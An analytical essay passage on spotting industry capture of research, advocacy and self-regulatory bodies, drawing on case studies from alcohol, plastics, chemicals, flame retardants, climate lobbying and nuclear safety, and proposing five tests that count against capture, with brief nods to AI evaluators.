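A critical blog, Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2017), found a similar problem in the study's press release, where Petticrew said that people who drink within the guidelines "shouldn't be too concerned when it comes to cancer". The blog suggested that Petticrew would probably have condemned an industry body for the same sentence. That is a good reason to remove names from statements before coding them.

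### Which signs separate industry bodies from independent ones

Some of the same researchers later added the missing comparison. *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019) compared the websites of 23 industry-funded bodies with 19 government health websites. Its coders agreed much more closely, at 0.74. Three of its measures roughly match the three message signs.

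| What the website does | Industry-funded (of 23) | Public health (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses individual choice and responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| Stresses scientific uncertainty, beyond the accepted point that nobody knows a safe amount | 7 | 0 |
| Gives no information on fetal alcohol syndrome, a severe result of drinking in pregnancy | 13 | 2 |

The difference on individual responsibility could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the differences on uncertainty (p = 0.009) and fetal alcohol syndrome (p = 0.003) are unlikely to be. So in this sample, an emphasis on personal responsibility was the poorest guide to who funded a site. The absence of a message did not show that a site was independent either, since 16 of the 23 industry sites did not stress uncertainty.

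Doubt about the evidence matters more when a government is considering a rule. *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* counted the industry's arguments in news coverage of cancer warnings on alcohol labels. Articles about a study in Yukon, Canada, contained 18 claims that the warning was unproven, incomplete or otherwise inaccurate, and articles about an Irish bill contained 25. There were also a few claims that the link between alcohol and cancer was too complex for one label. Deciding whether this is the fifth warning sign would require asking the companies what evidence would justify a label. If they cannot name any after decades of research, more evidence would probably not change their position.

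In submissions on Ireland's labels, the industry also presented the main issue as a small number of "problem drinkers", according to *Labelling the debate*. The World Health Organization had advised describing alcohol's contribution to cancer without adjectives such as "heavy" or "harmful", which imply that other drinking is safe.

An omission could be an oversight, so it helps to check whether an organisation corrects it once someone points it out. In *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to seven of the bodies that Lim and colleagues had criticised. Five had pregnancy advice for consumers, and all five covered the disorders that drinking in pregnancy can cause. The researchers found no such advice from the other two. On Drinkaware's British site, a search for "pregnancy" brought up a rebuttal of press coverage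 of the earlier study before the advice page. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that misinformation remained. However, three of the five researchers had worked on the earlier study. Their methods also differed from that study's, so they could not measure how much the sites had improved.

### Plastics makers and recycling

Recycling can also draw attention away from the amount of packaging that companies produce. *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000* (2012), by Elmore, describes the promise of recycling as a "powerful weapon" that the soft-drink, brewing and canning industries used against deposit bills in the 1970s and 1980s.

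In February 2024 the Center for Climate Integrity, an American campaign group, published a report accusing oil and plastics companies of deceiving the public about recycling for more than fifty years. The New Lede's *Plastics industry engaged in 50 years of fraud over recycling, report alleges* (2024) quotes several of the documents. A 1986 draft fact sheet from the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, said that recycling "merely prolongs the time until an item is disposed of". In the early 1990s an Eastman Chemical employee thought the industry would probably not "recycle [its] way out of the solid waste issue". In 1994 an Exxon employee told staff at the American Plastics Council, which was discussing recycling demonstration projects, that the company was "committed to the activities, but not committed to the results".

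These remarks show that people in the industry privately doubted a remedy the industry was promoting in public, but not that everyone knew recycling would fail. The Eastman remark is a forecast, and the Vinyl Institute's text is a draft. The doubters and the people who approved the advertisements may also have worked for different companies. Proving fraud would require comparing a particular public claim with what the company knew when it made the claim.

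The Center for Climate Integrity's selection of evidence also calls for some caution, because the group was building a case against the companies. Its *New Report Makes the Case for Legal Action* (2024) says openly that the evidence could support lawsuits.

Ross Eisenberg, president of the industry group America's Plastic Makers, said the report relied on "outdated, decades-old technologies" and misrepresented recycling today (Michigan Public, 2024). Recycling groups also pointed to their current successes in diverting plastic waste, according to *Report lays out recycling history, ‘fraud’* (Heffernan, 2024). Both replies concern what recycling can do now, whereas the charge was about what companies believed when they promoted it.

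### Comparing a message with what others knew

All three message signs can appear in honest work. People who drop litter are responsible for it, and even Gardiner, a severe critic of Keep America Beautiful, grants that litter was a real problem. Evidence of harm is sometimes thin. Lim and colleagues themselves describe the evidence of harm from very light drinking in pregnancy as limited, and evidence is often thin in disputes over messages about AI risk too. An organisation may also leave out a harm because another charity already covers it.

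A message is much better evidence when a reader can compare it with what independent experts said about the same harm at the same time. The date matters because an organisation is not at fault for missing a study that came out later. The experts should receive no money from the industry and, ideally, none from its opponents. The reader should also choose them before reading the organisation's statements, so that the reader cannot pick the expert who makes it look worst. Lim and colleagues left charities devoted to fetal alcohol syndrome out of their comparison websites, because such charities would naturally say more about the syndrome than a general health site.

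This comparison shows whether a message is misleading, but honest people can write misleading messages, so a reader who wants to judge intent needs to know what the funder said in private. The tobacco and plastics documents are valuable for this reason, but such files usually become public only after a lawsuit or a leak. Until then, a company's statements to its investors are a partial substitute, since it may have to describe risks to them that its public campaigns play down. If it warns investors about a harm that the organisation it funds never mentions, the organisation should explain why.

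In one example of the coding, Petticrew and colleagues quote the website of DrinkWise, an Australian body funded by the alcohol industry, as linking the cancer risk from alcohol to "patterns of drinking, particularly heavy drinking over extended periods of time".

| Warning sign | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility moves to users | Partly | The sentence puts the risk in how people drink, although the amount they drink does matter |
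| Rules must wait for more research | No | It says nothing about research or rules |
| The costliest harm is missing or blurred | Yes | It does not say that the risk of some common cancers begins at low levels of drinking |

The answer in the last row depends on the expert comparison. Petticrew and colleagues cite reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and the UK's Committee on Carcinogenicity, both completed by 2016, for the finding that the risk of breast, mouth and throat cancers starts at low levels of drinking, though it is small there. A warning about light drinking would apply to far more of the industry's customers than a warning about heavy drinking, so publicising this harm would plausibly cost the funders most.

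The next step is to read the rest of the website, as Drinkaware's advisers would insist. Elsewhere DrinkWise said that the amount a woman drinks over her lifetime affects her risk of breast cancer, so "blurred" is a fairer description than "missing". But its interactive guide to the body had links for the liver and the bowel and none for the breast. The website alone can't show whether someone wanted to protect sales or had just written a poor summary of the fact that heavier drinking carries more risk, though DrinkWise's private correspondence might.

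## Checking the lobbying: chemicals, flame retardants and climate

Legislatures keep dated public records of bills, testimony and votes, so an outsider can check much of an organisation's lobbying without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. The last three warning signs come mostly from these records.

7. The organisation appears when binding law is near.
8. It opposes binding law, or offers itself as a substitute for it.
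9. Members that break its rules suffer nothing.

The ninth sign applies only to bodies that set rules for their members. Researchers have looked unusually closely at one of these, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, because American law makes factories report their toxic emissions.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1985 another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, had a leak. Around this time Canadian chemical makers started Responsible Care, a set of voluntary codes. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the industry in 45 countries had adopted some version of it by 2000. In the United States, a trade body called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) introduced the programme in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

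Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry also expected stricter regulation, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. An early paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cites the researcher Michael Givel, who read the association's once-confidential documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it did not work for long, since by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original practices, up from 13% in 1988, though they might have come sooner without the programme.

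The six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. Companies had to achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement with a scheme to use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

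The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another through a trade association.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox had emissions data for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

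Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction and still lag behind companies that had made no commitment.

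The evidence that members improved more slowly is not very firm. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

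Their explanation has two parts. The first is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records are especially keen to join because they gain most from a membership that makes them look like everyone else. The second is moral hazard, in which a company joins, enjoys the better reputation and skips the expensive work because nobody checks. Both depend on outsiders not being able to tell good members from bad ones, and on an association that cannot or will not punish the bad ones.

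The lack of penalties explains the slow improvement better than adverse selection does, since members could do as little as they liked. The programme's first members already belonged to the trade association, and many must have joined it for other reasons. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later, or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

Comparing members with non-members is also risky because a company's reasons for joining may affect its pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using information about each company's other plants. For example, if New Jersey officials put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant there, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but the pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one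 in Louisiana then pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a more likely cause.

They applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out almost four years of progress.

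The method would give a misleading estimate if a company learned from cleaning up one plant how to clean up its others cheaply. The estimate also seems sensitive to the data and the model. In their earlier paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7–9% in some models and no significant change in others. But neither they nor King and Lenox found that membership reduced pollution on average.

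The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Members may have taken the safety codes seriously and neglected the pollution code because an explosion is very expensive for the company that owns the plant, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

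The industry benefited in any case. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others after the programme began.

### Outside certification

The association did eventually tighten the programme, adding a voluntary peer review in 1996 and announcing in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. When Lenox presented the pollution findings that year, an industry representative replied that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Compulsory certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by King's own Tuck School of Business, quotes King as saying that a federal report credited the research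 with a direct role in improving the programme.

Certification was meant to fix the problem King and Lenox had identified, but there is little evidence that it did. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of the certification paper, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and reports no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) makes a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also finds no significant effect.

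These results do not rule out a small benefit, or one that took longer to appear. They are less surprising because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and did not require any particular level of emissions. This kind of certification may still work elsewhere. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

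### Citizens for Fire Safety

Manufacturers add flame retardants to furniture foam and other household goods to make them harder to ignite. Some of these chemicals escape into dust, and researchers have linked them to cancer and neurological problems. From 2007, a group called Citizens for Fire Safety campaigned against American state bills to restrict flame retardants. It described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors, burn centres, community activists and industry leaders.

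In fact, Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) revealed in the Chicago Tribune that the group had three members: Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's three largest makers of flame retardants. The Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says* gives many of the dates in this timeline, partly from the account of Grant Gillham, the consultant who ran the group.

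| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2007 | A bill to ban some flame retardants passes the California State Assembly, and the three companies decide to form the group |
| 23 August 2007 | Gillham attends an interview for the job of running it, at the American Chemistry Council's office in Sacramento |
| 12 September 2007 | The bill fails in the state Senate by one vote |
| 2008–2010 | The group takes in about $17 million, all of it from members' payments and interest |
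| 2011 | A burn surgeon, David Heimbach, testifies against another California bill |
| May 2012 | The Tribune publishes its investigation |
| August 2012 | The group closes |

Gillham said the group spent $22 million to defeat the 2007 bill. The margin was one vote, so the campaign could easily have decided the result, which is more than anyone can show in most allegations of capture. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) reports that Gillham also claimed the group had killed 58 of 60 similar bills in five years. That figure is harder to interpret, because many bills fail even when no front group opposes them.

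Heimbach, a surgeon, told California senators about a seven-week-old girl who had died after a candle set fire to a pillow that contained no flame retardants. He had told legislators similar stories about a nine-week-old and, in Alaska, a six-week-old. The group paid him $240,000 in 2010 and 2011.

The reporters later explained their methods to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Callahan heard the testimony in California and then found the other versions. Heimbach had said that all the babies died at one Seattle hospital, so Roe searched 16 years of the county medical examiner's records and found no matching death. Heimbach first replied that he had not testified under oath, and later claimed he had changed the details to protect a patient's privacy. He gave up his medical licence under threat of disciplinary proceedings.

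The group itself was easier to expose. Its tax records listed its purpose as promoting the "common business interests" of members involved in chemical manufacturing, and its California lobbying forms named the three companies. Legislators who heard its witnesses could have looked up both.

The scandal also tested the American Chemistry Council, because the three companies were members and had to follow Responsible Care. Current and former Maine legislators asked the council to expel the companies for unethical tactics. Its chief executive replied in June 2012 that the council was not affiliated with Citizens for Fire Safety and had not supported it. When the group closed that August, the companies said they would do all their flame-retardant lobbying through an alliance within the council, according to Wilce (2012). All three were still members in 2015, when the council acknowledged that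 it had coordinated with the group but still denied supporting it. The public record contains no sign that the council penalised anyone for the campaign, though it is debatable whether the campaign broke any particular code.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition was more open about who belonged to it. In a letter to journalists, its executive director, Shlaes (1994), described it as an organisation of trade associations and private companies, established in 1989 "to coordinate business participation" in the debate on climate change. Governments had set up the UN's scientific panel on climate the year before and were preparing to negotiate a treaty. The coalition opposed binding limits on emissions, including those in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

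In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, who worked for Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for the coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes him as writing that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions on climate "is well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the main arguments of scientists who doubted that emissions were warming the planet, and found them unconvincing. The coalition dropped that review before approving the primer. Outsiders saw the draft only years later, when it emerged in lawsuits over state rules on vehicle emissions.

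The Global Climate Coalition's public statements emphasised doubt. One undated sheet, *The Challenge to Policymakers*, probably written a year or two before the primer, cited satellite data as evidence that the Earth was cooling. Scientists later found errors in the satellite record that had hidden a warming trend. In 1996 the coalition joined an attack on the UN panel's latest report. Critics accused the report's editors of "scientific cleansing", meaning that they had improperly removed expressions of doubt. Edwards and Schneider defended the panel's procedures in *The 1995 IPCC Report* (1997). In February 1997, ten months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the coalition's *Climate Models Issues and Challenges* stated that "no science exists to accurately forecast long-term climate change" and that policymakers could not rely on the models' projections.

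None of this flatly contradicts the sentence usually quoted from the primer, since someone can accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still distrust a forecast of how much. The New York Times, which reported on the draft in 2009, later added a note that a mid-1990s version of the coalition's background paper had accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming. The omitted section is stronger evidence against the coalition, because it shows that the coalition's own adviser had told it the leading arguments against human-caused warming were weak, and the coalition chose not to pass that on.

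Several large members came to see the coalition's position as a liability. BP and DuPont had left by 1997. In May that year BP's chief executive, John Browne, said that the time to consider policy was when a link between emissions and climate change could not be ruled out, without waiting for conclusive proof. Shell left in 1998 because it disagreed with the campaign against Kyoto. Ford left in December 1999, saying that membership was impeding its environmental aims, and General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and Texaco followed within months. The coalition closed in early 2002, after President George W. Bush had rejected Kyoto, saying that it had served its purpose.

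These departures gave outsiders useful evidence at the time, because the companies knew the coalition from the inside and some explained publicly why they were leaving.

### Building a timeline

To check an organisation's lobbying, an outsider can start by listing the bills, treaties and proposed regulations that would have cost its funders money, with the date of each vote or deadline. They can then add the organisation's founding, its large spending campaigns and every position it took. Committee transcripts, lobbying registers and published comments to government agencies will supply most of the entries. It is best to include laws on which the organisation said nothing, since a list made only from its own statements will miss them.

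A programme's founding date, which often attracts the most attention, proves little by itself, because a disaster gives honest people a reason to act too. Barnett and King mention Maine's lobster industry, which began to regulate itself after a collapse in the fishery had closed important canneries. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government think lack self-control. Companies in such an industry might want to improve, or to look as if they had, and would start a programme at the same time in either case. If, say, nine in ten sham programmes and eight in ten honest ones follow a scandal, learning that a programme followed one barely changes the odds that it is a sham.

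Timing is more informative when it closely matches a particular event. Citizens for Fire Safety began after one chamber passed a bill and before the other defeated it, and its first big campaign was against that bill. Responsible Care started almost five years after Bhopal and has continued for decades, so it is harder to explain as a response to any single law.

A better test is whether the organisation has ever supported a rule that would bind its funders. Mark Leno, a Democratic state senator in California, said that Citizens for Fire Safety had opposed all five flame retardant bills that came up there over eight years. Keep America Beautiful's president testified against a bottle-deposit bill. Opposing a single bill could be reasonable if it is badly written. The American Chemistry Council said it had opposed California's bills because they singled out a chemical without a review by relevant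 experts. An organisation that gives a reason like this should be able to describe a binding rule it would accept, and the reason is hard to believe if it has opposed bill after bill without doing so.

It also matters whom a rule would bind. In 1992 the National Association of State Fire Marshals, a group of senior American fire officials, asked for binding federal rules requiring flame-retardant furniture. This suited cigarette makers, who wanted to avoid having to sell cigarettes that were less likely to start fires. Callahan and colleagues found that Peter Sparber, a former Tobacco Institute executive, had helped to organise the association in 1989 and advised it, supposedly as a volunteer. For several years he billed the institute $200 an hour for this work.

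The marshals' leaders told regulators that they supported a national standard for cigarettes in principle, but then criticised the details of the tests needed for one. According to an internal R.J. Reynolds report, the lack of a standard test had delayed bills in 12 states. Tom Brace, one of the association's founders, regretted taking tobacco money but insisted that the marshals had made their own decisions after some "hot debates". Whatever their motives, the rule they pressed for applied to furniture makers, which a reader would have missed by recording only that they favoured fire safety rules.

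Support for a law that does bind the funders can still be hard to judge. In 2015 the American Chemistry Council backed a Senate bill to rewrite the main federal law on toxic chemicals. Nearly every major environmental group opposed it, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and one of their leaders, Ken Cook, argued that it was meant to stop states from setting stricter rules. The version that Congress passed in 2016 gave the Environmental Protection Agency more power to test and restrict chemicals, but it also limited what states could do. How much credit the council deserves depends on how the federal restrictions that followed compare with the state restrictions they displaced.

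## Industry-funded bodies with better records, and the tests that count against capture

All nine warning signs come from organisations that turned out badly. A sign is useful only if it is less common in honest organisations, and studying front groups cannot establish that. Three American bodies offer some comparison. Industry funds all or part of each, and each has a better record than the tobacco council or Citizens for Fire Safety.

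### The Health Effects Institute

From 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected people's health. The makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The EPA's head and the companies' chief executives then discussed how to produce research that both sides could trust. Those talks led to the Health Effects Institute, which opened in 1980 with Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, as its first chairman. Dan Greenbaum was the institute's president in 2022.

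The EPA and the vehicle industry normally each pay half of the institute's core budget. Both must agree on its board members, so neither can fill the board with its allies. The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. One selects studies by open competition, and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all results, including those that find no harm, with the reviewers' commentary. However, the sponsors have a say in its five-year research plan, so the third warning sign, a funder's influence over the research questions, is partly present.

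The institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, researchers had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the city with the most fine-particle pollution than in the city with the least. A study by the American Cancer Society covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these two studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress disputed the findings and demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants to keep it confidential. Harvard and the cancer society then asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

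This gave the institute a good opportunity to help its industry sponsors, because an analyst with the raw data and a free choice of statistical models can often find one that makes an effect look doubtful. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute chose the analysts. Thirteen teams applied. A panel of outside experts checked whether the qualified applicants had done research to support one side of the dispute over the limits, had worked closely with the original researchers, or had helped to write the EPA's review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

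Krewski's team audited a sample of the data and found a few errors, none of which mattered much. It then repeated the original calculations and got differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as before. Other models gave the critics some support. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, and in the Six Cities data it weakened substantially, but did not disappear, when the team allowed for the decline in pollution over the years. The institute published all of this, and its private sponsors did not review the text.

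It is less clear how much the result cost those sponsors. Vehicles emit fine particles, and the sponsors include makers of diesel engines. But Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* says the original findings proved costly to operators of fossil-fuel power plants, who were not the institute's core funders. A 2009 follow-up also went against polluters' interests. It found that deaths from heart disease linked to fine particles might be much higher than scientists had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

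The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published an early outside review of the institute. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) judged the research to be of high quality and found no reason to stop the funding. The review is limited evidence, because the institute had by then completed only four of its 49 projects, and the favourable findings rested partly on the opinions of EPA and industry officials, who were paying for the work.

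The balance between government and industry funding may not last. The Health Effects Institute's annual report (2025) shows that EPA grants for its original programme, on air pollution, fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Companies may therefore now be a much larger funder of that programme than the EPA. The institute as a whole still received more from government than from industry, because the EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy.

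### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and urged the industry to set and police higher standards of its own. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also hoped to escape tougher regulation, according to a 2011 report on nuclear safety by the consultancy StoneTurn, which draws on the work of the political scientist Joseph Rees.

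An outsider who checked INPO against the list of warning signs in 1980 would have been suspicious. It had appeared when new rules were near, the companies it inspected paid for it, and their executives sat on its board. Unlike Responsible Care, which began in much the same way later in the 1980s, INPO sent inspectors and had several ways to make companies listen to them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections. Around 2010, INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing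 and reviewing the report.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Rees calls this "management by embarrassment". A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

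Embarrassment alone might not have been enough. Plant owners buy insurance from a mutual company that they own together, and it charges less for sites with good INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none has tried. The owners also share the cost of one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what any one operator must pay. The nuclear power blogger Devanney argues that the Act makes the plants "the effective insurers of each other". The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, expresses a similar idea. A serious accident anywhere would also turn the public against every plant, so each company has reason to want the others inspected properly.

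The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough about them, INPO arranged more inspections and sent more letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. The company then proposed a restart plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO would probably not have treated a member this way if it existed only to protect its members.

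Over the following decades the plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission credits INPO with part of the improvement. Nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because every American nuclear operator is a member, which leaves researchers no comparable plants outside it, and because the NRC was inspecting the same reactors throughout.

The commission was much less impressed by the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil drilling and also lobbied for the oil companies. Industry officials told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The commission therefore wanted any safety institute for offshore drilling to be separate from the lobby group. In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed its exclusive focus on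 nuclear safety as one of five reasons why it works.

### What the public cannot see at nuclear plants

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. It argues that staff would be less candid with inspectors if their words might become public, and that a company facing public criticism would concentrate on defending itself and meeting the legal minimum. An advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader sued the NRC for some of INPO's reports, and the case ended in INPO's favour in 1993 after nine years.

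The argument about candour is plausible, but secrecy has also kept some safety information from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had decided not to send the industry a safety notice because INPO had already sent one. One of these notices concerned faulty settings on pressure relief valves at three plants. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public, so the public did not learn that the problem might affect other plants. Much of the information about particular incidents was available elsewhere, because plants had to report them to the NRC.

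INPO also replaced a little of the government's own work. In 1981 the NRC carried out ten special inspections of how plants were managed, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing something similar. NRC staff thought INPO's version was more thorough. The special inspections were separate from the NRC's roughly 6,000 safety and compliance inspections a year. In 1991 GAO found no sign that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspectors. The industry has sometimes wanted to go further. *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the NRC, describes an industry proposal to replace the NRC's engineering inspections with assessments by the companies themselves.

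The same group has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Some friendlier critics also wanted more openness. A review that the power companies commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, said the industry should publicly identify persistently poor plants. StoneTurn thinks publication would make INPO more powerful, and wants the companies to release the findings about their own plants.

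Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, because the secrecy also hides most of the evidence about whether INPO is strict. Peach Bottom became well known because the NRC closed it. Rees could study INPO closely only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, is a federal agency and had to release INPO documents under the Freedom of Information Act. If INPO had been lenient with a privately owned plant, the public might never have found out.

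### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Three associations of car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support other people's road safety work. About ten years later it became an independent research organisation, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. It is best known for its crash tests. More than 100 insurers now fund it, and IIHS's *Membership* says they collect 94% of American premiums for private car liability insurance.

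The arrangement differs from the other two because the institute monitors one industry and takes its money from another. Insurers pay for injuries and damaged cars, so they generally gain when crashes become rarer or less severe. A car maker can't respond to a poor rating by withdrawing funding. The institute also doesn't depend on car makers for access, since anyone can buy a car and crash it. Proposals to fund AI evaluators would have to find some substitute for this independent access.

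The insurers' interests differ somewhat from the public's. Insurers care about what they pay out, which includes the price of replacing a bumper but leaves out some of the harm people suffer in crashes. They may also prefer changes that lower their costs quickly. These are reasons to look carefully at the institute's choice of topics, but its funders have little reason to hide that a particular car is dangerous.

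### Five tests that count against capture

These cases show that industry money, industry executives on a board and a founding date close to new regulation can all occur in a body that does useful work. They also suggest five exclusion tests, which a captured body would find hard to pass:

- A. It publishes findings that cost its funders.
- B. No single company that it watches can choose it, end its funding or withdraw its access.
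- C. It backs binding rules that its funders oppose.
- D. It discloses its funders, contracts, redactions and staff interests.
- E. The companies it oversees improve more than comparable companies it does not oversee.

None of the three bodies passes all five, partly because some of the tests do not suit them.

| Test | Health Effects Institute | INPO | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Costly findings | Passes, though power plants bore much of the cost | Mostly in private | Cannot show it: poor ratings cost car makers, who do not fund it |
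| B. No single company in control | Passes | Largely passes, but the companies control it together | Passes |
| C. Backs rules its funders oppose | Takes no positions on policy | Unclear | Weak evidence: insurers rarely lose from rules on car makers |
| D. Disclosure | Publishes its sponsors, accounts and results | Fails on inspection reports | Names its insurers |
| E. Better results | Does not oversee companies | No American plants outside it to compare | Needs a comparison with unrated cars |

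Each test is also easy to fake. A captured body can satisfy test A on paper by criticising a fault that its funder has already fixed, or by publishing a serious finding after the decision it might have changed. It can also publish sound research that does the funder no harm, as scientists with tobacco council grants did for decades. An outsider should therefore look for signs that the work went against the funder's interests, such as an angry reply from the funder, a delayed product or a new rule. A finding that a rival of the funder is dangerous does not count as evidence against capture.

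Test B is easy to pass if the funders all want the same thing. Several cigarette companies paid for the tobacco council, and it could serve them all without any one of them controlling it. The Health Effects Institute is better protected because the EPA and the vehicle makers often disagree. It would be less protected if its funders were 28 vehicle makers and no EPA. The test also misses less direct kinds of dependence. An evaluator with a secure contract may still employ people who hope to work next year for the company it evaluates.

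The details of the rule matter a great deal for test C. A captured body may support a bill that has no chance of passing, or a weak national law that would cancel stricter state laws. It may also support regulation in principle but find fault with every draft, as the fire marshals did with cigarette standards. The simplest check is whether the funders lobbied against the same bill. Some honest bodies will never pass test C. The Health Effects Institute, for example, takes no positions on policy because its board fears that people would see its later results as a defence of those positions. This policy doesn't suggest capture, but it means the institute can't use the test to clear itself.

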